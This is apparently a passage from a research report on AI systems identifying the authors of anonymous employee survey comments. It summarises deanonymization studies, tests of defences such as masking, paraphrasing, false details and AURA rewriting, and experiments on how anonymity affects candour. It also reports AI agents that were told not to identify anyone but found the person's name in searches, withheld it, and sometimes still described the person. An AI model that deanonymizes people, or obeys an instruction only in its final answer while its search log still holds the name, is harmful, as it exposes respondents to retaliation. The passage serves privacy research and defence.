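Suppose a system finds the right comment for half of the people who commented, picks a wrong comment for 5% of them, and picks a comment for 5% of the people who didn't comment. The share of its matches that are right then depends on how many people commented. It is 91% if everybody did, 86% if 60% did, and 50% if only 10% did.

A system can limit this damage by answering only when its confidence is high. To test this, Lermen and colleagues took their split Reddit histories and added 5,000 people who had no match. They calculated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the system could still find at least 9% of the matches, with 90% of its answers correct.

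### What an employer can compare a comment with

An employer has years of its employees' emails, along with their chat messages, support tickets and past performance reviews. All of these are under the employees' names, and many cover the same subjects as the survey.

*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how much such a record helps. It examines whether an AI company can recognise people from their earlier conversations when they send requests through a service that hides their names. One of its datasets contains software developers' instructions to AI coding agents. The researchers removed file paths, web addresses, usernames and project names, and treated the first three quarters of the conversations as the known history. They then tried to attribute the rest by using embeddings to find the most similar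 conversation in that history. They also included developers who had no history.

When set to wrongly report a match for 10% of outsiders, the system correctly linked at least one conversation to its author for 50% to 75% of the roughly 30 developers with a history. The developer's side of a typical conversation was only 58 words, close to the length of a survey comment.

In a second dataset, of general chats with OpenAI's models, the pools held 500 to 1,500 known users and the system identified at most about 10% of them. Pool size can't explain the whole difference between the datasets, because the developers in the first had left about 27 conversations each and the general users about seven. The developers probably also returned to the same project repeatedly, which would make them easier to identify, but would help less in a team where everyone works on the same project. A developer with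 several new conversations also gave the system several chances to identify them, whereas an employee usually writes one comment per question.

Chat logs also reveal what people know. Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026), in *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, had seven AI models estimate people's expertise from 27,188 messages that 43 users had posted on Slack, a workplace chat service. For the 27 people who also rated their own skills, the best model's estimates were off by 21% on average. A manager could still use such rough estimates to work out which two or three people understand the system that a comment complains about.

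Employers have begun using AI on this material, mostly to track mood and productivity. *Employee listening* (Green, 2026) reports that software can detect a drop in a team's tone on Slack and email but can't identify the cause, so a Gartner analyst advises employers to keep asking staff directly. In Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), a psychologist at the survey firm Qualtrics says language models can now show how strongly people feel about an issue and what they intend to do. The same article describes a lawsuit in which 26 Meta employees allege that the company scored their productivity from keystrokes, screen content, messages and email, and used the scores to choose whom to lay off. A judge declined to halt the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case.

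Employers are keeping more of these records. *As workplace surveillance grows* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that thousands of employers track their workers' productivity and communications, and quotes a labour researcher who says AI lets them build "dossiers" on individuals. *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (Irish Times, 2026) describes growing pressure on staff to communicate in ways that let AI harvest the information. New York law requires employers to give written notice before they monitor email or internet use, but Green notes that whether it covers a tool that analyses Slack depends on what the tool collects.

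Requests to workplace AI tools also leave a record. According to *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026), Microsoft's compliance software logs every exchange with its Copilot assistant and copies the text into a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, which compliance staff can search. An employee who asked Copilot to polish a survey comment would leave a draft there under her name. Illingworth adds that there is no documented case yet of an employer disciplining anyone over what they typed into such a tool. None of these articles describes an employer using AI to find out who wrote a survey comment.

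### Minimum group sizes

Most survey software sets a minimum group size and withholds results for any smaller group. Great Place To Work's minimum is as low as five people, but TechTarget reports that employers set it at 30 to 50 for written answers. A minimum stops a manager from filtering 40 comments down to the two or three from long-serving women in one office.

A minimum group size gives much less protection against someone who recognises the writing. Picking one author out of ten takes 3.3 bits of information, and raising the minimum from ten to 50 adds only 2.3 more. One man interviewed by TechTarget thought he could probably pick out some members of his own team "from a mile away".

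Scores have a different weakness, because a manager can sometimes work out one person's rating by subtracting one permitted result from another. Suppose ten people rate their manager's fairness from 1 to 5, and the software shows an average of 3.8, so their scores add up to 38. One person then leaves the company, and the software shows an average of 4.0 for the remaining nine, whose scores add up to 36. The manager can tell that the person who left gave a 2, which could hurt her if she still needs a reference.

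Both groups were well above a minimum of five. Rounding to one decimal place doesn't hide the score, because in groups of ten or fewer every possible total gives a different rounded average. The result is exact as long as the other nine scores are the same in both calculations. If the averages come from two separate surveys, some of the nine may have changed their scores, so the manager gets only an estimate.

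A manager can work out one person's score even if nobody has left the team. The manager could compare the whole team's total with the total for everyone who has served less than ten years. If that filter excludes only one person, the difference is that person's score. Software can block this by also withholding any result that leaves out too few people. It is harder to stop a manager from comparing a new report with a saved copy of last month's.

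### How far to believe a match

Suppose someone in a department of 40 submits an unsigned comment, and a manager has a tool that compares it with each person's emails and flags likely authors. The tool flags the true author 80% of the time and any other person 5% of the time. On average, it will produce 0.8 correct flags and 1.95 wrong ones (5% of 39 people), so the probability that a flagged person is the author is 0.8 / 2.75, or about 29%.

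A flag raises the chance that a person wrote the comment from 2.5% to about 30%. A manager who treated a flag as proof would therefore accuse the wrong person about seven times out of ten, even though her tool correctly clears 95% of the people who didn't write it.

If the office, gender and length of service have already cut the pool to four, a flag is much stronger evidence of authorship. The tool produces 0.8 correct flags and 0.15 wrong ones on average, so a flagged person has an 84% chance of being the author. This assumes that the tool can tell these four apart as easily as it can the rest of the department. But they may well do similar jobs, and similar candidates were harder to tell apart in Gloire and Mitra's experiment. If the tool wrongly flags each of the other three 20% of the time, the chance falls to 57%.

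When AI systems fail to identify someone, they often name the wrong person. In AgentDoxx, the test suite of imaginary interviews, a model sometimes found the interviewee's name in its search results but settled on another answer. Wen and Li found that 81.6% of those answers named a specific wrong person. Such errors occurred in at most about 7% of the cases in which the name had appeared.

Someone wrongly identified in a department is a colleague of whoever ran the search, whereas in AgentDoxx she was usually a stranger. She may have no good way to clear her name. If the survey is truly anonymous, no record can show that she didn't write the comment. If it is confidential, the operator could clear her only by breaking its promise of confidentiality.

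### From the web to the workplace

No published study appears to have tested AI systems on real employee comments, using the employer's own emails and chat for comparison. The evidence that small workplaces are easy to search comes from other settings, where it was easier to identify a writer when there were fewer candidates and when samples of their writing were available. A small employer has few candidates and already holds samples of their writing.

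Such combinations can fail. *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms* (2026) concerns methods that identify programmers from their code. The methods did well on programming competition entries but found no useful signal in real coursework when searching the full pool of students. According to the paper, a shortlist helps an instructor only if it is much smaller and more accurate than a random one, especially when a false suspicion has serious consequences. Comments from one team may resemble coursework in that many people write briefly about the same things.

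A common objection is that AI changes little because managers could always guess who wrote a comment. Lermen and colleagues partly agree, since they think their systems use the same clues as a skilled investigator and mainly reduce the cost. Gloire and Mitra offer some evidence against the objection. They asked 20 graduate researchers to identify an author from among five specialists, and the researchers ranked the true author first 11% of the time, compared with 42% for the model. But random guessing would have scored 20%, so something about the test must have misled the researchers or given them no useful clues. The researchers also had no reason to know the candidates' work, whereas a manager has read her team's emails for years.

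The objection is probably right for a manager who knows her team of eight well. It is weaker for people who don't know the authors, such as a new manager, a director three levels up or an HR department looking at 2,000 comments. They used to need someone who knew the team, and an AI system with access to the company's email could take that person's place. The system could also turn a manager's hunch into a name with a score beside it, which she might find easier to act on even if the score is unreliable.

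Companies that run confidential surveys hold the comments and, for a time, the respondents' names, so they could test how well AI identifies who wrote each comment, as Hal Daumé III did with his conference's peer reviews. But they have less reason than he did to publish the results, since a high success rate would make their surveys harder to sell.

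## Redacting and rewriting comments to hide their authors

The company that runs a survey receives the comments before any manager does, so it could edit them first. Whether editing helps depends on how a comment reveals its author. A comment can do this through names (the author's own or those of colleagues, sites and projects), through writing style, or through circumstances that only a few people share, such as having moved over from sales.

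The circumstances described in a comment are harder to hide than names or writing style. Software can delete the names and tidy the style, and a complaint will still make sense, but removing the circumstances often leaves little of it.

### Seven conditions compared

Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 of the imaginary interviews in AgentDoxx, using twelve configurations of AI models, all but one with web search. They sampled the 143 from interviews whose respondents at least one of the twelve had already identified, which is why the success rate on unedited text, 75.1%, is much higher than on the full set. The results show how much a defence helps someone an AI system can already identify, not how likely an AI system is to identify an ordinary respondent. Some of the first successes would probably not recur on a second attempt, so the comparison may slightly overstate how well every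 defence works.

| Defence | Characters changed | Mean accuracy | Best single system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masking names | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Paraphrasing phrases that past attacks relied on | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Masking names, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Deleting phrases that past attacks relied on | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replacing details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
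| Telling the AI not to identify anyone | none | 21.6% | 58.0% |

The mean includes some weak systems, such as GPT-4.1 Mini without web search, which identified only 11.2% of the unedited interviews. Anyone determined to find an author would choose a strong system, so the last column is a better guide to the risk.

Wen and Li masked the interviews with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that finds and hides names and similar identifiers. It hid little, because they had already removed people's names from every interview. The remaining clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a span of years. Wen and Li report that at least one system still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews after masking. That is also the rate for the best system, Kimi K3, on its own, so the true figure is higher unless the other eleven identified no one that Kimi K3 missed.

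### Hiding the style

Paraphrasing is the obvious defence against recognition by style. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make their style less identifiable without changing the content, then asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon to identify the authors. On peer reviews from the team's own circle, accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%. On Reddit comments, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 16.8% to 10.4%. Accuracy changed least on stories and research papers, and authors about whom a model had learned a lot remained easier to identify. The test did not include Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the study.

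People can also disguise their own style. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, repeated a 2012 study that lacked a control group. In 2019 they collected about 7,000 words of existing writing from each participant, then an essay of about 500 words describing their neighbourhood. They randomly assigned people to write the essay normally, change their style in any way they liked, or imitate the novelist Cormac McCarthy.

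With ten candidate authors, a conventional stylometric program picked the right one for 37% of the normal essays, 14% of the disguised ones and 22% of the imitations. Translating the normal essays into German, Japanese or both and back into English lowered the rate to between 24% and 29%. The 2012 study had made disguise look more effective because it compared the program's accuracy on disguised essays with its accuracy on people's existing writing, where a recurring subject could help identify the author.

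The groups were small, with 17 to 27 writers each, and the program was much less capable than current AI models. It also worked mainly from features such as common function words and letter sequences, whereas a colleague reading the same essay would notice which neighbourhood it described. Translation sometimes kept misspellings such as "optomistic", which could point to the author, and it turned one man's job as a T-bar "installator" into "information".

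Rewriting works better when it targets a particular writer's habits. *I Am No One* (2026) used a small open model to profile each author's style from five samples, then rewrite text to depart from that style. The score for authorship attribution, which combines precision and recall, fell from 66 to 26, compared with 53 after ordinary paraphrasing. A survey company would need to know who wrote a comment to choose the right samples, so this method suits the respondent better than the company.

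Eletive's survey software already includes an *AI Writing Assistant* that adjusts the style and tone of anonymous comments, although the vendor presents it as a way to write more clearly. Wang and colleagues advise people at high risk to use only offline tools, because an online service can expose them in other ways. An employee who polishes a comment in her company's Copilot takes this risk.

The attackers in all these tests of disguise depend at least partly on style. Pham and colleagues matched developers' requests to their earlier ones by comparing meanings, and found that rewriting made almost no difference. A developer who keeps returning to one project is still writing about that project after a change of style. One tool they tried pushed every message towards a formal register and the active voice, and another replaced identifiers with placeholders and removed emoji, catchphrases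 and unusual capitals. Adding text designed to mislead the embedding model about the subject did not meaningfully change how many developers the attack identified either.

Wojtek Kubik, head of product for employee experience at Qualtrics, told TechTarget that the company was testing whether generative AI could rewrite employees' survey answers in a style different from their own. He hoped this would make people more comfortable answering and let employers collect written answers from smaller groups. TechTarget gives no measurements from the trial.

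The second of those hopes could backfire. If an employer cuts the minimum group size from 50 people to ten because the writing style is now hidden, anyone who mentions a revealing circumstance becomes easier to identify, since fewer colleagues could have written the comment.

By November 2024, Qualtrics was offering Comment Summaries, which uses AI to condense written answers into themes (CXM, 2024). Qualtrics says this lets managers analyse the feedback without compromising anonymity. A summary completely removes a respondent's writing style, and it also removes identifying circumstances unless it repeats them. But a problem that only one person has noticed is unlikely to become a theme.

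### Hiding the circumstances

An employee might ask a chatbot to remove anything revealing from a comment. *Beyond PII* (2025) tested this on comments from which a reader could infer something personal about the writer. Given a simple request, ChatGPT blocked the inference in 50% of the comments. Rescriber, a tool built to remove personal information, detected such information in only 78% of the comments. Among those, it blocked the inference 24% of the time when it used placeholders and 12% when it used vaguer wording.

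Wen and Li's false details worked better for how little text they changed. A language model found each revealing fact in an interview and replaced it with a plausible but untrue one of the same type, which kept every system from identifying the speaker in 44 of the 143 interviews. The method failed on others partly because the model missed some of the passages that gave away the same fact. Several systems also noticed the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and kept the candidate who fitted everything else.

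False details are a poor choice for workplace feedback. If the software changes "sales" to "finance", readers may suspect somebody in finance, and anyone who investigates the complaint will start in the wrong department.

Wen and Li also used records of successful attacks to decide what to delete. GPT-5.4-mini read the attackers' search queries, the results and, where available, their reasoning, and marked the phrases that had identified each person. A small open model then learned to find such phrases in new interviews. It found about half the phrases GPT-5.4-mini would have marked, and deleting its choices reduced mean accuracy to 35.1%. These deletions removed about six times as much text as masking names did, which presumably explains some of the improvement. Because the model learned from attackers who searched the web, it may miss details that only colleagues would recognize, such as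 who covers the Friday shift.

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tried to remove an author's circumstances from a text without losing its substance. Their system, AURA, first has an AI agent try to identify the author by searching the web. It then takes a standard list of eight traits, such as age, occupation and location, and adds the kinds of detail that helped the agent. A model rewrites the text until another model can no longer infer any of these, for up to five rounds. AURA treats the phrases that changed as risky. It then returns to the original text, writes four alternative sets of replacements for only those phrases, and chooses mainly by how little each set reveals, breaking ties by how little content is lost.

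Li and colleagues tested it on 53 of the real interviews that Anthropic had published, all of which an AI agent had previously linked to a person or a small group. After each defence, three AI models with web search tried to identify the interviewees again. The researchers paired facts about who each interviewee was with facts about what that person reported, then counted the pairs that a model could still recover.

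| Defence | Interviewees identified, out of 53 | Paired facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, with detailed instructions on what to preserve | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, with a one-line request | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting against the eight traits | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with traits chosen for each interview | 0–7 | 69.4–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

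The two single rewrites show the trade-off most clearly. The one with detailed instructions preserved more of the content, but the attackers identified about twice as many people. The random replacement in the last row satisfies differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can depend on one person's data, but it destroyed the text at the setting shown. At the loosest setting, it kept 59.3% of the paired facts, and the attackers identified between four and ten people.

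AURA reduces this trade-off but doesn't eliminate it. The versions that chose traits for each interview kept 95% to 98% of the facts about what people reported and 70% to 75% of the facts about who they were. That is encouraging for feedback, since an employer mostly needs to know what went wrong. But when a problem is specific to one person's job, it is hard to separate what went wrong from who reported it.

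Rewriting also introduces errors. Li and colleagues paid people to compare rewritten passages with the originals, and these reviewers found something false in about 13% of AURA's rewrites and in 8 of 16 passages produced by the one-line request. A false statement in a complaint could discredit its author or harm the person the complaint is about.

The attacking models in AURA could use only the web and their training data, and they were older than today's best models. Li and colleagues warn that stronger models may find clues that these missed. To hide an employee from her manager, the first step would have to include what the manager knows. The survey company would then be searching employees' emails for clues to who wrote each comment, which is the kind of search employees fear.

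### Telling the AI not to identify anyone

An instruction against identifying people had the lowest mean in Wen and Li's comparison, but the systems responded to it very differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, never named anyone. Llama 4 Maverick named someone in 139 of 143 interviews and was right slightly more often than without the instruction.

The instruction mainly affects the agent's final answer. By then the agent may already have found the person's name on the web, and it can obey by leaving the name out. Across all twelve systems, the instruction reduced the share of cases in which the name appeared in the search results from 76.6% to 43.8%. In 37% of the cases where a system declined to name anyone, the name was already in its results. One agent ran eight searches, two of them containing the person's real name, and then returned an empty list of candidates.

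Anyone who can open the search log can read the name there. Of the answers that withheld a name, 58% still described the person. One described a research fellow in biochemical engineering, gave the two institutions, and mentioned an unusual type of lectureship.

An instruction to the model can protect respondents from an analyst who doesn't want to identify them, if the model follows it and nobody reads the log. But a manager who wants to know who wrote a comment can leave the instruction out.

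### One complaint, rewritten

Suppose a medical courier firm surveys a department of 40 people, nine of whom sign temperature logs for refrigerated vans. One of the nine has checked the vans alone on Fridays at the Harbour Road depot since her colleague Dana left. Her supervisor is Martin. The table shows her comment through successive rewrites and how many people in the department could have written each version, judging by its content.

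| Version | Text | Possible authors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Tbh since Dana left Ive done the Friday van checks at Harbour Road on my own, and twice now Martin's told me to sign the fridge log for vans I never opened!!" | 1 |
| Names masked | "Tbh since [name] left Ive done the Friday van checks at [place] on my own, and twice now [name]'s told me to sign the fridge log for vans I never opened!!" | 1 |
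| Paraphrased | "Since a colleague left, I have done the Friday van checks alone. My supervisor has twice told me to sign the temperature log for vans I had not inspected." | 1 |
| False detail | "Since a colleague left, I have done the Tuesday van checks alone. My supervisor has twice told me to sign the temperature log for vans I had not inspected." | 1, but the wrong person |
| Circumstances deleted | "My supervisor has told me to sign the temperature log for vans I had not inspected." | 9 |
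| Generalised | "Staff sometimes feel under pressure to approve checks they have not completed." | 40 |
| Generalised again | "There are some concerns about procedures." | 40 |

Masking and paraphrasing a comment about a Friday shift make it look anonymous, but anyone who knows the rota can still name the author. Changing Friday to Tuesday casts suspicion on whoever works Tuesdays and sends an auditor to the wrong logs.

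Deleting the circumstances is the first step that hides her from the head of the department, and it still leaves a complaint worth investigating. An auditor no longer knows to start with Fridays at Harbour Road, but can compare nine people's logs with the vans' movements. After the next rewrite, the firm doesn't know what kind of check the complaint is about and could do little more than send everyone a reminder, and the last version gives it nothing to act on.

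So one useful version hides her, but only because eight other people sign the same logs. If she were the only one who signed them, any text that mentioned the logs would identify her.

That version may not hide her from Martin, who knows whom he told to sign. If she is the only person he has pressured, he will recognise any rewording that keeps the incident, so only the vaguer versions offer her any protection. None of the experiments measured this risk, because no attacker in them had witnessed the events described. To protect her from Martin and still get the vans checked, the firm would have to keep the comment from him and give it to somebody outside his line of management. She would then have to rely on that person's discretion, as in any confidential survey.

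## How fear of being identified changes what people say

The van checker at the courier firm decides what to write before she knows who will read it. If she expects Martin to recognise her, she may score her department 4 out of 5 and leave the comment box empty. Redacting or rewriting comments can't help the firm then, because she hasn't written one.

Candour is how closely a respondent's answers match their beliefs. A candid answer can be wrong if the respondent is mistaken. An employee who exaggerates a grievance because nobody can trace it is being harsh but not candid.

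Shading means answering less than candidly for fear of the consequences. Ticking boxes at random to finish sooner isn't candid either, but it doesn't count as shading because the motive isn't fear.

### What the respondent believes

Actual identifiability is the chance that someone could use the means available to them to link an answer to the respondent who wrote it. Perceived identifiability is the respondent's estimate of that chance. Only this estimate can affect what they write, but the actual chance matters later if someone tries to identify the respondent.

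Survey designers can unintentionally make respondents feel identifiable. *North American Genetic Counselors' Perceptions of Identifiability From Demographic Questions on Surveys* (2026) found that counsellors worried more when demographic questions were very specific or were combined, and that feeling identifiable could lead people to change their answers. The response rate to the profession's regular status survey fell from an estimated 50% in 2020 to 38% in 2024. The researchers suggest that feeling identifiable may have contributed, but they don't know the cause. All their participants were generally willing to take surveys, so the study probably missed the most worried counsellors.

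Changing how risky a survey seems doesn't always change people's willingness to take part. *Communicating disclosure risk in informed consent statements* describes a study in which an online panel read differently worded confidentiality promises for imaginary surveys. The wording affected how risky people thought taking part would be, but had little effect on whether they said they would. Perceived risk must therefore be only one of the things people consider.

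### When speaking is worth the risk

*Toward a Benefit-Cost Theory of Survey Participation* proposes that people take part in a survey when they judge that the benefits outweigh the costs. The same reasoning can describe what someone says once she has started. She speaks if

G > p × H

where G is the good she expects from speaking, p is the chance, in her own estimation, that someone will identify her, and H is the harm she expects if they do.

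Suppose the van checker would pay £500 to have the vans checked properly, and thinks her comment has a one-in-five chance of achieving this. G, her expected gain from commenting, is then £100. If Martin found out, she expects he would cut her overtime, costing her £2,000. She will write the comment as long as she thinks the chance of his finding out is below 5%.

If an employee reads that AI systems can match anonymous comments to emails, she may raise her estimate of the chance of being identified from 2% to 15%. Her expected harm from commenting then rises from £40 to £300, and she keeps quiet, even if the firm has no such system.

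Her colleagues may react differently to the same news. Suppose they all expect £100 of good from speaking and raise their estimates of the risk of being identified from 2% to 15%. Those who would lose less than about £670 if identified go on speaking, and those who would lose more than £5,000 were already silent. Only the people in between fall silent because of the news. A firm could therefore see little change in its survey results either because its staff feel safe or because most of them stopped being honest years ago.

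The highest risk of being identified that a respondent will accept is the good they expect from speaking (G) divided by the harm they expect if identified (H), so doubling the harm halves that risk. If two managers deserve the same complaint and staff expect similar good from making it, the manager who punishes critics will receive fewer complaints. A worse manager also gives staff more to gain from complaining, which raises G, so staff will speak up less only if H grows faster. With a vindictive manager it probably does, since people who expect punishment tend to doubt that complaining will change anything.

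The model is crude because it treats a 1% chance of losing £10,000 like a certain loss of £100, and someone with no savings would fear the first much more. It also allows only for speaking or staying silent, although a respondent can choose how much detail to give. If the van checker writes "There are some concerns about procedures", she runs almost no risk, but the comment is almost useless. She has probably removed more detail than any software would have, because she can't tell which details are safe.

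Anonymity can also make feedback less effective. *The Effect of Anonymity in Upward Performance Evaluations* found that when employees volunteered negative feedback, managers changed their behaviour less if the feedback was anonymous than if it was signed. Requiring everyone to give feedback reduced the difference. Perhaps managers can more easily dismiss an anonymous comment as a grudge when it comes from a volunteer than when the whole team had to answer. Employees who know that anonymous feedback has less effect have less to gain from giving it, even though it is safer.

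### Two departments in the wrong order

An employer can still compare departments if employees withhold complaints at the same rate in each one. If a third of complaints go unreported in every department, the totals are too low but the worst department still ranks worst. Retaliation makes the rate differ between departments, so the ranking can be wrong.

Suppose the courier firm has 40 people in billing and 40 in dispatch. The billing manager takes criticism well, and 10 of the 12 people with a serious complaint about the manager report it. The dispatch manager punishes critics, and only 6 of the 24 people with a serious complaint report it. How the two departments' results compare depends on what the people who don't report their complaints do instead.

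| | Billing | Dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with a serious complaint | 12 of 40 (30%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Staff who report it | 10 | 6 |
| Complaint rate if the silent staff answer "no complaint" | 25% | 15% |
| Complaint rate if the silent staff don't return the form | 26% | 27% |
| Response rate if the silent staff don't return the form | 95% | 55% |

If the silent staff fill in the form but hide their complaints, dispatch looks better run than billing, although it has twice as many unhappy people. This happens whenever dispatch staff with a complaint are less than half as likely to report it as billing staff with one.

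If the silent staff skip the survey instead, the two departments look about equal, but the employer can see that nearly half of dispatch didn't answer. The response rate doesn't show which answers are false. Pressing staff to take part could therefore make the results worse, if people who would have skipped the survey give false answers.

If a department's staff become more afraid of being identified between one annual survey and the next, complaints can fall and make the manager appear to have improved. An AI developer that counts the safety concerns its teams raise could likewise mistake a drop in concerns for an improvement in safety.

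### Experiments that varied anonymity

To measure how much people shade their answers, researchers need to know the truth from another source, and they usually don't. For *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, Ong and Weiss (2000) gave a questionnaire to 155 undergraduates and had independent information about cheating for 79 of them. Of the students who had cheated, 25% admitted it when the questionnaire was confidential and 74% when it was anonymous. Telling students that a behaviour was common or rare made no difference.

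This study directly compares the two kinds of promise that survey firms often blur. The percentages come from at most 79 people split between two conditions, so the true gap could be much narrower or wider. But with a gap of that size between two departments, the one with more complaints would appear to have fewer, even if it had nearly three times as many as the other.

*Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys* (Diekmann, Höglinger and Jann, 2012) summarises another experiment with known answers, a 2008 study by Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau of people who had done badly at university. Of those with a poor grade average, 83% falsely denied it to a telephone interviewer and 62% falsely denied it online. Of those who had received an unsatisfactory grade, 33% falsely denied it by telephone and 20% online. People were more honest online although they were probably no harder to identify, since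 the researchers must have been able to check both groups' answers against what they already knew.

Armies screen returning troops for mental illness and depend on honest answers. Fox News' *Mental health tests don't catch all troubled troops* describes a study of US soldiers who completed the army's standard assessment, which isn't anonymous, and were also offered an anonymous version. Soldiers reported symptoms and asked for help two to four times as often on the anonymous form. Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Warner, one of the researchers, cited soldiers' concerns about their careers and how others would see them.

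Among the soldiers who screened positive for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), 20.3% said they were uncomfortable answering honestly on the official assessment. That seems too low to explain the underreporting, because if reports at least doubled under anonymity, roughly half or more of the soldiers with symptoms had left them off the official form. Either some of them were uncomfortable and didn't say so, or they had other reasons for not reporting symptoms, such as not wanting treatment.

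Asking people whether they gave inaccurate answers because they feared being identified may not reveal how many did. *Are Adolescents Sensitive About Sensitive Data?* describes a school survey in which students who say they worried about, for example, friends seeing their answers are asked whether the worry stopped them from answering completely accurately. An employer could add the same question to a staff survey, but anyone who distrusts the survey has a reason to answer that question inaccurately too.

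The American soldiers' two forms differed in purpose as well as privacy, since the official one could lead to a referral. Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) came closer to changing only privacy in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* In early 2009 they gave questionnaires to 611 British service personnel in Iraq, alternating between a form that asked for no identifying information and one that asked for name, date of birth, service number and address. They promised everyone that commanders would not see individual answers and that nobody would be referred for care.

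| | Named form (296 people) | Anonymous form (315 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Symptoms of common mental disorders | 18.1% | 22.9% |
| "I would be seen as weak" | 34.2% | 46.6% |
| "Leaders discourage the use of mental health services" | 4.6% | 9.3% |
| "My leaders would treat me differently" | 53.7% | 57.3% |

The differences for common mental disorders and for being treated differently were small enough to be due to chance. The PTSD figures represent only 5 people on the named form and 15 on the anonymous one. Fear and colleagues asked about 11 beliefs, found a significant difference on three, and did not correct for testing so many, so one of the three could be a fluke.

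The statement that leaders discourage treatment is the most interesting one for workplace feedback because it criticizes superiors. Twice as many people agreed with it on the anonymous form. Yet answers to other questions about leaders hardly changed, including whether leaders would blame someone for seeking help. Removing names made people more willing to say some things about their superiors, but apparently not others.

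Most of these experiments asked people to admit something about themselves, whereas feedback more often asks them to criticise somebody else, who may then retaliate. Antonioni found in 1994 that employees gave their managers higher ratings when the managers would know who had rated them than when the ratings were anonymous. Workers at a garment manufacturer in Bangladesh likewise reported more harassment by their supervisors when the survey gave them plausible deniability. Neither result can be checked against a record of what the managers did, but fear of a manager seems unlikely to make employees more honest about him.

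### When anonymity makes answers worse

The most anonymous survey is not always the most accurate. In experiments with students, Lelkes and colleagues (2012) found that complete anonymity sometimes produced more admissions of undesirable behaviour but made reports less accurate. They attribute the lower accuracy to people taking less care over answers they will never have to account for.

This need not contradict Ong and Weiss. A student knows whether he cheated, so only fear keeps him from answering accurately, and anonymity removes that fear. When a question takes effort to answer and the answer embarrasses nobody, anonymity removes a reason to make the effort. Scoring a manager on twenty statements involves both fear and effort, and it is hard to predict which matters more.

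Who people are accountable to also matters. In *Subordinate Ratings of Supervisor Performance*, Doyle had 150 people watch videos of four trainers and rate them. One group rated anonymously, one was accountable in a way that encouraged them to please, and one was accountable for being accurate. The group accountable for accuracy beat the anonymous group on one of four measures of accuracy, how well raters judged the trainers' overall performance relative to one another. It also did better on that measure than the group encouraged to please, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

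Doyle's participants had nothing to fear from strangers on a video, so the experiment measures the benefit of accountability without its usual drawback. In a real firm, an employee who must justify her ratings to her own manager has a strong reason to please him. She could instead justify them to someone outside his line of management, who would want them to be right. The survey would then be confidential rather than anonymous, and this arrangement would work only as long as she trusted that person more than she feared her manager.

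### Talking to an AI interviewer

Employers increasingly use an AI system as that outside listener. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Tamme and Levin, 2026) studied a global management consulting firm whose staff fill in a short survey and then discuss the same themes aloud with an AI interviewer in the same session. The study compared ratings and conversations from 44 people's first sessions. Between 9 and 18 of them (20% to 41%) gave a favourable rating and later voiced a substantive concern, depending on how high a rating has to be to count as favourable.

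An employer that looked only at the ratings would have missed these concerns. That supports the argument's fifth premise, that readers of the answers can't see what is missing, at least for scores. But a favourable rating with a concern attached doesn't prove that the respondent shaded the score. A consultant can like her project, rate it 4 out of 5 and still think the hours are unsustainable.

The conversations are better evidence that employees shaded their answers. Employees softened their concerns, deflected responsibility and limited how much they disclosed, and the extent varied with how legitimate they thought the listening process was. Tamme and Levin call this "bounded disclosure". The interviews drew out concerns that didn't show in the ratings, but employees still held something back. The study had no comparison group of people who spoke to a human or on a truly anonymous line,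 so it can't show whether the AI made employees more or less open.

Some people may tell an AI more than they would tell a person. The university graduates in the 2008 experiment were more honest with a web form than with a person on the telephone, and an AI interviewer may feel more like the form. *An exit interview is an expensive time to discover a management problem* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report claiming that workers would be more honest with an AI than with a human when leaving a job. That claim is about hypothetical behavior, and people who are leaving have less to lose than those who stay.

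Job applicants, by contrast, have a motive to mislead because they want the job. Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, reports a study which found that candidates behave differently when an AI conducts the first interview, not always for the better, and that the AI can't tell when they exaggerate. Talking to an AI instead of a person may reduce their embarrassment, but it doesn't remove that motive.

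A planned randomised trial could settle some of this. In *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance*, Tamme and Levin (2026) write that causal evidence on AI listening is lacking, and propose to study about 2,000 consultants at a global strategy firm. Some would have a weekly conversation with an AI agent, some a human coach and surveys, and some no structured way to give feedback. In a sample month, only about 19% of the firm's existing weekly surveys contained any written comment, which may be one reason a firm would want conversations.

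The planned trial also shows how such a system can give staff a reason to be careful. To test whether speaking up improves performance, the researchers intend to link survey data to each consultant's performance ratings through a persistent personal identifier. Consultants who know this may be less candid with both the AI and the coach. If they fear the AI's records more than the coach's memory, the trial could find that people are less open with an AI, even though the record is what deters them.

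AI interviews may also make people easier to identify while making them feel more anonymous. Talking to an AI can feel private because no human is listening, and employees who say more as a result leave a longer transcript that someone can search later. The AI's follow-up questions draw out details that make a person easy to identify, as they did for the scientists in Anthropic's published interviews.

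### When reviewers' names leaked

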